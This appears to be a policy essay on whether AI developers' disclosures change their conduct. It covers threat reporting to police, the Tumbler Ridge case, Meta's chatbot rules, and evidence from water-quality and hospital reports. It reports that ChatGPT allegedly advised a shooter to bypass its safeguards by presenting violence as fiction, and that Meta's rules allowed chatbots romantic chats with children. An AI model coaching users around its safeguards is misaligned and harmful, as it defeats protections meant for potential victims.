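In August 2025, OpenAI described in a blog post what happens when it detects users who are planning to harm others (quoted in Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*). A small team reviews the conversations and can ban the accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement." The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

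The post was public and fairly clear, but it was mainly about how ChatGPT handles mental health crises, so people worried about surveillance might not have thought to read it. Al-Sibai also complained that the post didn't make clear which kinds of conversation a human would review. In the passage she quoted, OpenAI did not promise to tell users that someone had read their conversation.

People may also read conversations for reasons unrelated to danger. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that contractors who checked the accuracy of pictures edited with Microsoft's Copilot could see users' instructions and uploaded photographs. A notice that mentioned only threats would leave out this kind of review, which could reach people who had raised no suspicion.

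According to an arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), a woman in Florida told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software detected the statements, and a team of human reviewers read them and reported her to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at her home without incident.

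Tom's Hardware checked the court records for its article *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. They list a felony charge filed on 30 September for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, with the woman's arraignment set for 2 November. The records confirm the charge, which is only an accusation, but not Anthropic's part in the case. A local television station reported Anthropic's part, citing investigators, and Anthropic had not commented publicly when the two articles appeared.

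According to the sheriff, the woman later said she used AI like a "diary". If so, she may not have expected anyone to read what she wrote, although a person under arrest has an obvious reason to say this. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". A user who read the policy would have learned that Anthropic might report her. But DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that many Americans know little about the privacy of AI chats, so if she didn't know this, she was probably not unusual.

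What users know about monitoring could affect whether they have committed a crime. The Florida statute covers threats made in a way that lets another person see them, and Tom's Hardware suggests that a chatbot conversation may qualify. If the case goes to trial, the defence might argue that the woman thought she was writing privately, and the prosecution might point to the privacy policy. The court would then have to decide whether publishing a policy makes users responsible for knowing its contents.

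This was at least the third conversation with Claude to reach the police since August, by Tom's Hardware's count. San Antonio police, acting on an FBI alert, arrested a man over questions about shooting at a primary school. In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest or charge the user.

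OpenAI has made similar reports. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend "by the end of this month", according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included making written threats, and the court sentenced him to eight years' probation. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) attributes the report to OpenAI's automated system. This is probably loose wording, since the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and OpenAI had said that human reviewers make these decisions.

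The public can't tell how often such reports are mistaken. Anthropic publishes figures on the requests it receives from governments, but Tom's Hardware noted that these leave out reports the company makes on its own initiative. Anthropic listed no emergency requests from law enforcement for the second half of 2025, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that it had told the police nothing in an emergency.

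### When silence is justified

Someone planning an attack could use detailed notices to learn how to avoid detection. OpenAI gives this reason for publishing only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. It is a persuasive reason to keep detection methods secret, but it hardly justifies hiding a change of model. Skilled attackers are the users most likely to read the logs, and the logs listed GPT-5.2. Leaving the notice off the screen mainly kept the information from people who had no reason to look for it. Attackers could try different wordings until the notice stopped appearing, but they can already do the same with refusals.

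Those people needed the information for their work. A programmer who gets poor code from a weaker model may waste an afternoon rewriting her instructions. A researcher who compares models might publish GPT-5.2's results under the name of its successor. Both could avoid this if they saw the model's name beside each answer, and OpenAI would give away almost nothing by showing it.

Notices in sensitive conversations need more care. A grieving user might feel hurt if she saw a banner saying that ChatGPT had classified her as distressed. Showing only the model's name wouldn't have that effect, and OpenAI could put the reason behind a link for anyone who wanted it. This wouldn't satisfy the subscribers who wanted to turn the system off, but they would no longer have to guess when it was on.

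Protecting other people is a much better reason for not telling a user. In May 2026, deputies in Florida received a tip from xAI, sent through the national clearing house, that a user of X had made sexual images of children with AI. They arrested a man in July, according to Local 10's *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026). If xAI had told the user when it sent the tip, he would have had around two months to delete evidence. A user who has threatened to kill someone might act sooner if he learned that the police were coming. In cases like these, developers should let the police decide when the user finds out.

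This reason becomes weaker once the danger has passed. The man in San Francisco may have heard from the police, but a user the police decide not to pursue might never learn that a company reported her, or be able to explain that she was writing a thriller. Mistaken reports could also become more common, because developers face pressure to report more people. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account the company had identified months before the attack.

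A developer could write to such users later, after checking with the police that a letter wouldn't endanger anyone or spoil an investigation. The police might be slow to answer, and some victims would need protection for years, so many users would still hear nothing. Publishing totals would be simpler. Anthropic already publishes figures on government requests, and it could add the number of reports it makes on its own initiative and, where it knows the outcome, how many led to a charge.

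## In other industries, does telling the people affected change what firms do?

A notice can help people who never read it if having to send it makes the company behave better. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment on privacy notices couldn't test this because it measured only how consumers responded. The best evidence comes from American drinking water suppliers, which Congress required to report on contamination every year. After that, suppliers that had to publish their reports recorded about a third fewer health violations than researchers would otherwise have expected. Mailing the report to every customer, instead of just publishing it, had no reliable extra effect.

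### The law on drinking-water reports

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits contaminants in tap water, and suppliers must tell customers when they break a limit. Many didn't, according to the Transparency Policy Project's case study *Disclosing Contaminants to Improve Drinking Water Safety*. In 1993, a microbe in Milwaukee's water made 400,000 people ill and killed more than 50. Three years later, Congress amended the law to also require suppliers to write an annual report for their customers. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998.

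EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1998) requires a water supplier's report to name the source of the water, give the level of each regulated contaminant detected beside the legal limit, and explain in plain language the health concern behind any violation. How a supplier had to deliver the report depended on which of four size bands it fell into, based on the number of people it served. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, counted 46,900 suppliers across the four bands.

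| People served | What the supplier had to do with its report | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | provide it on request | 25,847 |
| 501 to 9,999 | publish it, for example in a local newspaper | 16,906 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | mail it to customers | 3,732 |
| 100,000 or more | mail it and post it online | 415 |

The actual rules were slightly more complicated. Congress required every supplier to mail its report by default, but a state's governor could waive that requirement for suppliers serving fewer than 10,000 people. Suppliers serving 500 people or fewer still had to write a report and tell customers once a year that they could ask for it.

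A supplier serving 9,000 people had to publish its report, much as an AI developer posts a policy on its website. A supplier serving 11,000 had to send the same kind of report to its customers, which is closer to a developer emailing its users. If direct notice makes organisations behave better than publication does, violations should have fallen further among suppliers serving more than 10,000 people.

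### Separating the law's effect from everything else

Violations might have fallen after 1998 anyway, and large suppliers differ from small ones in many ways besides their reports. Baker and colleagues used two methods to address these problems.

Matching means pairing each supplier that faced a requirement with a similar one that didn't. For each supplier serving more than 500 people, the researchers looked for a smaller one that was in the same part of the country, had the same type of owner and water source, and had broken the rules about as often before the law changed.

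Differences-in-differences means comparing how much the two groups changed, instead of where they ended up. Here is an invented example. Suppose 100 suppliers had to start publishing reports, and together they went from 20 violations a year to 15. Their 100 matched suppliers, which didn't have to publish, went from 18 to 17. Something other than publishing must explain the second group's improvement, and it probably helped the first group by about as much. The estimated effect is therefore

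(15 − 20) − (17 − 18) = −4

or four fewer violations a year, a fifth of the original 20. Somebody who looked only at the publishers would have credited the law with five.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were already changing differently before the law. Baker and colleagues tested for an effect as if the law had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, and found none for any of these false dates. This is good evidence that the groups were changing in similar ways before the reports began.

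### What the two studies found

The earlier study seems to make a strong case for direct notice. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that the policy led larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, to reduce their total violations by 30–44% and their more severe health violations by 40–57%. Before 1998, these suppliers had each committed about one violation every two years, according to a later commentary by Bennear and Olmstead. The reduction in total violations therefore amounts to roughly one fewer per supplier every five to seven years.

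But the study compared suppliers that mailed their reports with smaller ones that had to do less. The largest suppliers that mailed reports also had to post them online, and Massachusetts had too few suppliers in each size band for the study to estimate the effect of each method separately. A reduction of 30–44% might therefore have come from mailing, from posting online, or from making the results more public in any way.

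Bennear and Olmstead joined Baker for the national study partly to separate these effects. The three researchers used data for 1990 to 2001 and counted only health-based violations, in which a supplier exceeded a limit or failed to treat the water properly. The figures in the table are violations per supplier per year. An asterisk marks an estimate that would be unlikely if the true effect were zero.

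| Requirement | Change among suppliers that had it | Change among matched suppliers | Estimate, testing each requirement separately | Estimate, testing all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | −0.023 | +0.015 | −0.039* | −0.036* |
| Mailing | −0.048 | −0.039 | −0.004 | −0.018* |
| Posting online | −0.056 | 0.000 | −0.059* | +0.001 |

The estimate for publishing, which is the famous one, is a reduction of 0.039 health violations a year per supplier. Suppliers serving more than 500 people averaged 0.119 a year, so this is a drop of about 33%. It would mean about one fewer violation every 25 years for a single supplier, and about 800 fewer a year across the 21,000 suppliers of that size.

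Whether mailing or posting online seemed to have any further effect depended on the comparison. When the researchers tested each requirement separately, against suppliers in the size band below, posting online seemed to help and mailing didn't. When they tested all three together, against the smallest suppliers, mailing seemed to help and posting online didn't. They concluded that "the fact rather than the method" of disclosure made suppliers respond.

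### How much to trust the result on mailing

"No robust effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect". Given the margin of error in the separate estimate for mailing, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 22% fewer violations to 16% more. The combined test's estimate, a reduction of about 14%, is well within that range. The difference between zero and 14% would matter a lot to a regulator, but we can't tell from these data which is closer to the truth.

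Some small suppliers also mailed their reports, either because their state still required it or because they chose to. Baker and colleagues point out that voluntary mailing would make the estimated effect too small. Mailing required by a state would do the same, since in both cases the comparison group would include suppliers that mailed reports.

A further check casts some doubt on the publishing result. The suppliers that had to publish include all the large ones that also had to mail. When Baker and colleagues excluded those by keeping only suppliers serving fewer than 10,000 people, one version of their model showed a similar effect of publishing. The other, which allowed for a more complicated relationship between a supplier's size and its violations, showed no clear effect. The researchers suggest that larger suppliers may account for much of the response.

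That could mean that larger suppliers have more engineers and money to fix problems, or that mailing mattered after all, since these were the suppliers that had to mail. The researchers tested the second idea by comparing suppliers serving 10,000 to 100,000 people with those serving 501 to 10,000, and again found no significant effect of mailing. So the study gives fairly good evidence that making reports public reduced violations, but much weaker evidence about whether a newspaper notice would have worked as well as a letter.

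The comparison suppliers also got slightly worse after 1998, which accounts for nearly two-fifths of the gap in the simple averages. EPA increased the number of contaminant limits from 31 in 1990 to 83 in 2001, and new rules can be much harder on small suppliers. Meeting a revised arsenic limit, for example, cost as much as $407 per household at the smallest suppliers and about $1 at the largest. If small suppliers were struggling with new rules, some of the difference attributed to the reports would actually be due to those rules. The researchers adjusted for size, which should remove some of this problem, though probably not all.

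Finally, recorded violations can fall without the water getting cleaner. States don't report every violation to EPA. One audit found that they correctly reported 76% of health-based violations but only 16% of failures to test the water or report the results, so Baker and colleagues left out the second kind. Earlier research also found that some suppliers timed or chose their samples to avoid recording a violation. Checking for this nationally would have meant reading paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers.

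Adding more chlorine kills more microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. Customers worry more about microbes, so a supplier that cared only about its report might also have added more chlorine despite the by-products. Baker and colleagues found no sign of this, although they had only 642 by-product violations over 12 years to work with.

### How many customers read the reports

Only a minority of people read the water reports, though far more than read software licences. Gallup surveyed 1,000 households by telephone for EPA in August and September 2002. In EPA's *Analysis and Findings of The Gallup Organization's Drinking Water Customer Satisfaction Survey* (2003), 37% remembered seeing a report and 29% said they had read it. Of the 232 people who had read one, about 16 (7%) said they had changed how they used tap water.

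EPA took the 7% as a sign that the reports hadn't alarmed people. That is reasonable. By EPA's count, 94% of Americans were getting water that met federal standards, so most readers had no reason to change anything.

The 29% may be too high, because Gallup called within a month or two of the reports' arrival. When the Water Quality Association, a trade body, ran a survey in 2001, about seven months after the reports arrived, only 17% of respondents recalled receiving and reading one. *Public Reactions to Annual Reports on Drinking Water Quality* (Johnson 2003), a summary of several New Jersey surveys, found that 26–30% of customers remembered receiving a report their supplier had mailed three or four months earlier.

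People had expected to read these reports more than they did. In *Utility Customers' Views of the Consumer Confidence Report of Drinking Water Quality*, Johnson (2000) surveyed customers of one New Jersey supplier before the first reports went out, and about two-thirds said they would read the report carefully every year. Only 28% of the people he wrote to replied, and they were probably more interested in reading about water than those who didn't.

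More recent figures are no better. In 2017, the Water Quality Association reported that 62% of households had not received a water quality report or didn't know whether they had, up from 56% two years earlier (*Survey Shows Majority of Households Don't Read Water Quality Reports*, Water & Wastes Digest, 2017).

Many readers also missed the most important fact in the report. In one of Johnson's experiments, customers looked at a mock table with only two contaminants, one of them over the limit. When the table gave only the numbers, 32% agreed that a violation had occurred. When the supplier added a short account of the violation, as EPA requires, 63% agreed, but over a third still didn't recognise it.

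The reports were sometimes poor. In 2003, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, examined reports from 19 cities. The Transparency Policy Project says that some cities left out the health effects of contamination or made them hard to find, and that many made sweeping claims about safety despite breaking federal limits. Like AI developers, the suppliers were writing about their own conduct.

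An urgent notice can do more for its readers than an annual report. *When water safety violations arise*, an article in The Journalist's Resource, describes a study that compared how North Carolina households responded to prompt and delayed notices of bacterial contamination between 2004 and 2015. According to the article, prompt notices led people to buy bottled water and avoid illness. Those households benefited whether or not their supplier improved. Likewise, an AI user who learns at once that a weaker model is answering her can do something about it, even if the developer changes nothing.

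Since 2013, EPA has let water suppliers post the report online and mail only a short notice saying where to find it. A newer EPA rule requires suppliers serving 10,000 people or more to provide reports twice a year from 1 January 2027, according to the Massachusetts regulator MassDEP's page *EPA 2027 Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions*. The second report, due by 31 December, must include an update on the first half of the year where one applies, according to the *CCR Final Rule Summary* (2024) from ASDWA, which represents state water officials.

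The 2013 change could be a good test of a short notice with a link, which is what most AI developers would probably send. Baker and colleagues' data stop in 2001, so they don't cover what happened when suppliers stopped sending the full report.

### Why suppliers improved

Researchers usually suggest that disclosure can change an organisation through its customers, politics, or what its own staff learn. These explanations matter because an AI developer is in a very different position from a water supplier, and disclosure that works by embarrassing a city council might have no effect on a software company.

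Customers are very unlikely to have driven the improvement in water. A household can't switch suppliers without moving house. It can buy bottled water, but Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use, even on generous assumptions, so the supplier would lose very little business.

Political pressure is more plausible. About half of the suppliers are publicly owned, and a mayor might want to avoid having to explain a contamination report to voters. In their commentary, Bennear and Olmstead thought this explanation best fit their Massachusetts results. They doubted suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to send the same data to the state.

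Fifteen years later, the same two researchers and Baker instead thought the most likely explanation was that suppliers had learned and improved their processes, though they had no data on what any supplier did internally. They reasoned that if voters were pressing suppliers to improve, the effect should be larger where people are richer, better educated or more inclined to support environmental rules. They found no consistent difference by income, race, education or party. The reduction also lasted through 2001, which suggested permanent changes such as new equipment or better procedures.

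This argument isn't very convincing. The researchers knew only which county a supplier was in, and EPA's data assigned large suppliers that covered several counties to one of them at random. Such crude data could easily hide a real difference. A manager's fear of a bad headline also needn't depend on how the county votes. And if that fear led him to buy a new filter, the improvement would last as long as if he had bought it because he learned something.

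The results for small suppliers also suggest that writing the report wasn't enough to improve a supplier. Suppliers serving 500 people or fewer had to write one too, though they only had to hand it over on request, and on average they didn't improve. The simplest explanation is that suppliers behaved differently when they expected other people to see the results, although the small ones may have lacked the staff or money to act on what they learned.

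The timing fits this interpretation. In Baker and colleagues' year-by-year estimates, the reduction had already appeared in 1998, before any customer had received a report. Suppliers knew by then that anything they did wrong that year would appear in one. Complaints from customers who had read a report therefore can't explain this early reduction, but suppliers' fear of such complaints could.

### Public and private hospital reports

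*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) more directly separated the effect of publicity from the effect of hospitals learning their own results. It compared 24 Wisconsin hospitals, whose quality an employers' cooperative had reported publicly, with two other groups in the state. The researchers randomly assigned hospitals in those groups to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

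Hospitals with poor results did more to improve when the report was public than when it was private, which suggests that learning from the report was not their only reason to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), a follow-up by the same researchers two years later, found that the 24 hospitals had improved in obstetrics, one of the areas in the report. It found no sign that patients had moved to better hospitals, so concern for reputation seems to have been enough to bring about the improvement.

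The hospitals in the public report weren't chosen at random. The cooperative chose hospitals in its own area, which may have differed from those in the rest of the state, so comparing the private and no-report groups with each other is fairer than comparing either with the 24 hospitals in the public report. Still, the hospital study, like the water studies, shows that organisations can respond to publication even when few of their customers do, which matters for AI.

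### What could work for AI

AI users can leave far more easily than water customers. Someone who dislikes a developer's policy can cancel her subscription and be using a rival within minutes, so the threat of losing customers, which was the weakest pressure on water companies, could be the strongest on AI developers. But she needs to know how the companies differ, and few users read the documents that might contain this information. Business customers can exert more pressure because they can pay a lawyer to compare terms, and developers lose a lot of revenue when they leave.

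Leaving also protects some people much better than others. Users harmed by a weaker privacy policy can go elsewhere, but if a developer weakens its safeguards against biological weapons, most of the people at risk may never have been customers. Those people can press for change only through journalists, legislators and regulators, who don't need a personal notice because they can read the published policy.

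AI companies could also learn from their own reporting, since an employee who has to write down how a model behaved in safety tests may notice a gap in the tests. But AI has little that resembles a water violation. For drinking water, EPA sets a limit, the supplier takes a sample, and the result is either over the limit or under it. AI developers mostly write their own commitments, often in ambiguous terms, and nobody routinely counts how often they break them. For example, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many users it has rerouted by mistake.

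Without such a count, an AI developer's annual letter to users could describe its policy but not how well it had kept to it. The water reports show that organisations may improve when they must publish their failures, but the reports are much weaker evidence about the effect of publishing intentions. Illinois's outside audits, due from 2028, may produce something closer to a record of failures.

### Restaurant grades

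The most famous evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurants, but it hasn't held up well. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade, usually A, B or C, on a card where customers could see it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

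Restaurant grade cards seemed very likely to work because they were short and posted on the door, where a customer who saw a C could still choose another restaurant. Jin and Leslie also found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that customers had begun to respond to the grades.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the illness data. They added more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report by law, and the 20% reduction disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness there was bound to fall as the outbreak ended. When the researchers applied the original method to other southern California counties, which hadn't changed their restaurant grading, they found the same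 apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie used differences-in-differences, the same basic method as the water studies, and an outbreak in one region was enough to mislead them. The national water study is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers tens of thousands of suppliers and controls for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. The Massachusetts study covered only one state, which is another reason to give more weight to the national figure.

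Inspection scores rose, but the reanalysis does not settle whether the cards made kitchens cleaner. The policy was meant to reduce illness, and the reanalysis undercuts most of the strongest evidence that a simple, well-placed notice can do that.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had examined it closely. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was too high.

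Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 on average and earned less than guessers who didn't know, whose average guess was about $17.

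The researchers suggest that a warning can make advisers feel free to exaggerate, because the other person has had fair notice. Advisers may also exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. Unlike these participants, real advisers have reputations and repeat customers, so the effect could easily be smaller outside the laboratory.

A water supplier discloses results, which it can improve the next year, whereas the coin-jar advisers disclosed a motive, and nothing they did afterwards could change how that disclosure looked. Many of the notices an AI developer might send are more like the advisers' warning. If OpenAI tells subscribers that it may switch their model at any time, it has given them fair notice but has no particular reason to switch less often. It might have one if it also had to tell them how often it had switched models and how many of those switches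 were mistakes.

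## Has disclosure changed what AI developers do?

Developers have changed their rules and products after embarrassing facts came out. In the two best-documented cases, journalists revealed the facts and governments applied much of the pressure, with little sign of pressure from users. Developers have also published fuller safety documents, but outside reviewers haven't found a matching improvement in the developers' behavior.

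### What would count as evidence

Rewriting a policy doesn't necessarily change what a developer does. A change in conduct would be, for example, a model refusing something it used to answer, or staff reporting a user they would not have reported before. The change should also come after the disclosure, or at least after the company knew a disclosure was coming.

If a company drops a rule because a reporter asked about it, we learn little about what an email to users would have achieved. It can also be hard to attribute a change to disclosure, because a lawsuit, a minister's threat or a death might have produced it anyway.

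Researchers studying water reports could compare thousands of suppliers. There are far fewer large AI developers, and a scandal usually involves only one at a time, so the best available method is to put the events in chronological order. This can rule out explanations in which the supposed cause came after the effect, but it will often leave several others.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta had an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, that defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. One passage allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters made the rules public on 14 August 2025, in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, and reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them.

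After Reuters sent it questions earlier that month, Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Users can't have forced this change, because they hadn't yet heard of the rules, but Meta must have expected an article.

The later changes are harder to explain. On 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation, and by the end of the month 44 state and territorial attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety. On 29 August, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

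Unlike deleting a paragraph, retraining a chatbot and closing off a feature are changes in conduct. But by then Meta was dealing with a senator and the attorneys general as well as the article. The article probably prompted those officials to act, so disclosure deserves some of the credit, though politicians may have done more than readers to bring about the changes.

The effect also had limits. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to release the revised rulebook, so outsiders couldn't check what the new rules allowed.

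We can't tell what would have happened if Meta had been required to publish the rulebook from the start. Its lawyers might never have approved the passage about children, or they might have left it out of the published version and let the chatbots behave the same way.

### OpenAI before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained that human reviewers had examined the account after an automated system detected it, but that the company did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

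About a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI published its standard for referrals that August in the blog post about monitoring. Outsiders could then read the standard but could not know how OpenAI had applied it in this case.

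OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. The Journal's article appeared on 20 February, and four days later Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the ministers said afterwards they were "disappointed". BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported that the justice minister threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach.

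O'Leary replied on 26 February with a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police "per the request of the Ministers", which is clear evidence that the request led to the promise. She also promised to get better at catching banned users who return. OpenAI had discovered the shooter's second account after her name became public.

The most important change in the letter is harder to credit to anyone. OpenAI's reviewers could now judge that violence might be imminent even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

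But she also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If so, the work started before the shooting, and neither the Journal's article nor the ministers can have prompted it. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. OpenAI was already under other pressure in 2025, including a wrongful-death lawsuit and press coverage of violence linked to ChatGPT. That pressure may have led it to revise the criteria, or its staff may have concluded that the old ones were too strict.

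Later commitments followed government demands more closely. On 5 March, Solomon asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have the company look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). By 25 September, OpenAI had reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the national police's cybercrime centre, according to Solomon's office (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). The office added that it would be "premature to say they are sufficient".

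That statement is better evidence than OpenAI's promises because it came from a government with no obvious reason to flatter the company. It still doesn't show how many old cases OpenAI sent to the police, or whether any of them involved real danger.

The scandal also led OpenAI to publish more. In *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), OpenAI described how software flags a conversation, how trained staff review it, and how a smaller number of cases are investigated further. It stated that its referral criteria were flexible and that people could appeal enforcement decisions. Users can learn much more about the process from this document than from the August 2025 post, but not which conversations will trigger it.

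### Notices to parents and limits on violent content

On 16 July 2026, OpenAI began directly notifying parents when it deactivated a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violent threats or acts, provided that the parent and teenager had linked their accounts. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) credited advice from Moonshot, a firm that works to prevent online violence, and didn't mention Tumbler Ridge. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* connected the notices to Tumbler Ridge. That connection is reasonable, but OpenAI had been expanding its parental controls since autumn 2025 and might have added the notices anyway.

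A notice like this could help a family act before someone gets hurt. OpenAI couldn't have sent one when it banned the shooter's first account, because parental controls didn't exist yet. Even now, a family gets a notice only if the teenager has agreed to link accounts and OpenAI sends the alert. In October, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that OpenAI's existing alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. That finding doesn't cover the new alerts about violence, but it is a good reason to test them.

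On 30 October, OpenAI announced limits on violent content that would take effect over the following few weeks. ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their questions seemed harmless. It would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. It could also end a chat if the user seemed to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI might pause the account if this happened repeatedly.

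At least four things had put pressure on the company in the preceding six weeks:

- British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September.
- Three days later, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction.
- In October, eight American states sued over alleged harm to users, especially teenagers, and asked courts to order changes to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.
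- Common Sense Media published its findings the same month.

The new limits address some of these complaints directly. The limits on past attacks apply whatever reason a user gives for asking, so as written they no longer let her get the details by claiming to be writing a novel. But we can't separate the effect of the Mother Jones article from that of the lawsuits, and OpenAI had also been tightening its safeguards since at least the spring.

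OpenAI announced at the same time that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown and no earlier figure for comparison. The number therefore can't show whether the new criteria led OpenAI to report more people. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months, which could eventually answer that question.

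OpenAI has been much less willing to disclose what happened in the original case. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported, on the same day as the new limits, that the company had also gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. OpenAI may have legitimate legal or privacy reasons, and the police said that every company they sent requests to had complied. But the public still has to rely mostly on OpenAI and on leaks to judge why its reviewers decided as they did.

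### Who had the information

Journalists uncovered Meta's rulebook and OpenAI's decision about one account, which the companies had not published. These cases are good evidence that exposure can change what a developer does, but weaker evidence about routine publication, where a company chooses the words and nobody is surprised.

Governments were better placed than users to act on the information. Solomon could call executives to a meeting and threaten legislation. A ChatGPT subscriber angry about Tumbler Ridge could cancel, but no account of the case suggests that OpenAI was responding to cancellations.

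Governments also want different things than users do. Ministers and bereaved families wanted OpenAI to report more people, and OpenAI moved in that direction. A user who writes violent fiction would prefer that it report fewer. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), expected the stricter approach to flag more people wrongly, and compared it to earlier systems that had flagged parents for photographing their children in the bath.

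A company that responds to disclosure may therefore respond mainly to whoever complains most effectively. The people OpenAI would wrongly flag had no representative at the meeting in Ottawa, and most of them couldn't have known the change would affect them. This is one reason to tell users directly, even if governments are much better at forcing a company to act.

OpenAI's users may have had more influence over the labels on rerouted answers, although OpenAI seems to have planned the Codex notices anyway.

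### Scores for transparency

Single cases can mislead, so scores that cover many developers over several years are more useful. The longest-running is probably the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led by Stanford researchers created in 2023. The team checks which of 100 items each company discloses, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, and how people use its model.

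| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | researchers searched for public information themselves |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | companies submitted reports, which could include new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | many items were new, as were some companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI |

The rise in 2024 is some evidence that public scoring works, because companies disclosed facts that they hadn't published before. But the team had also started asking them for the information, so part of the rise may come from better collection.

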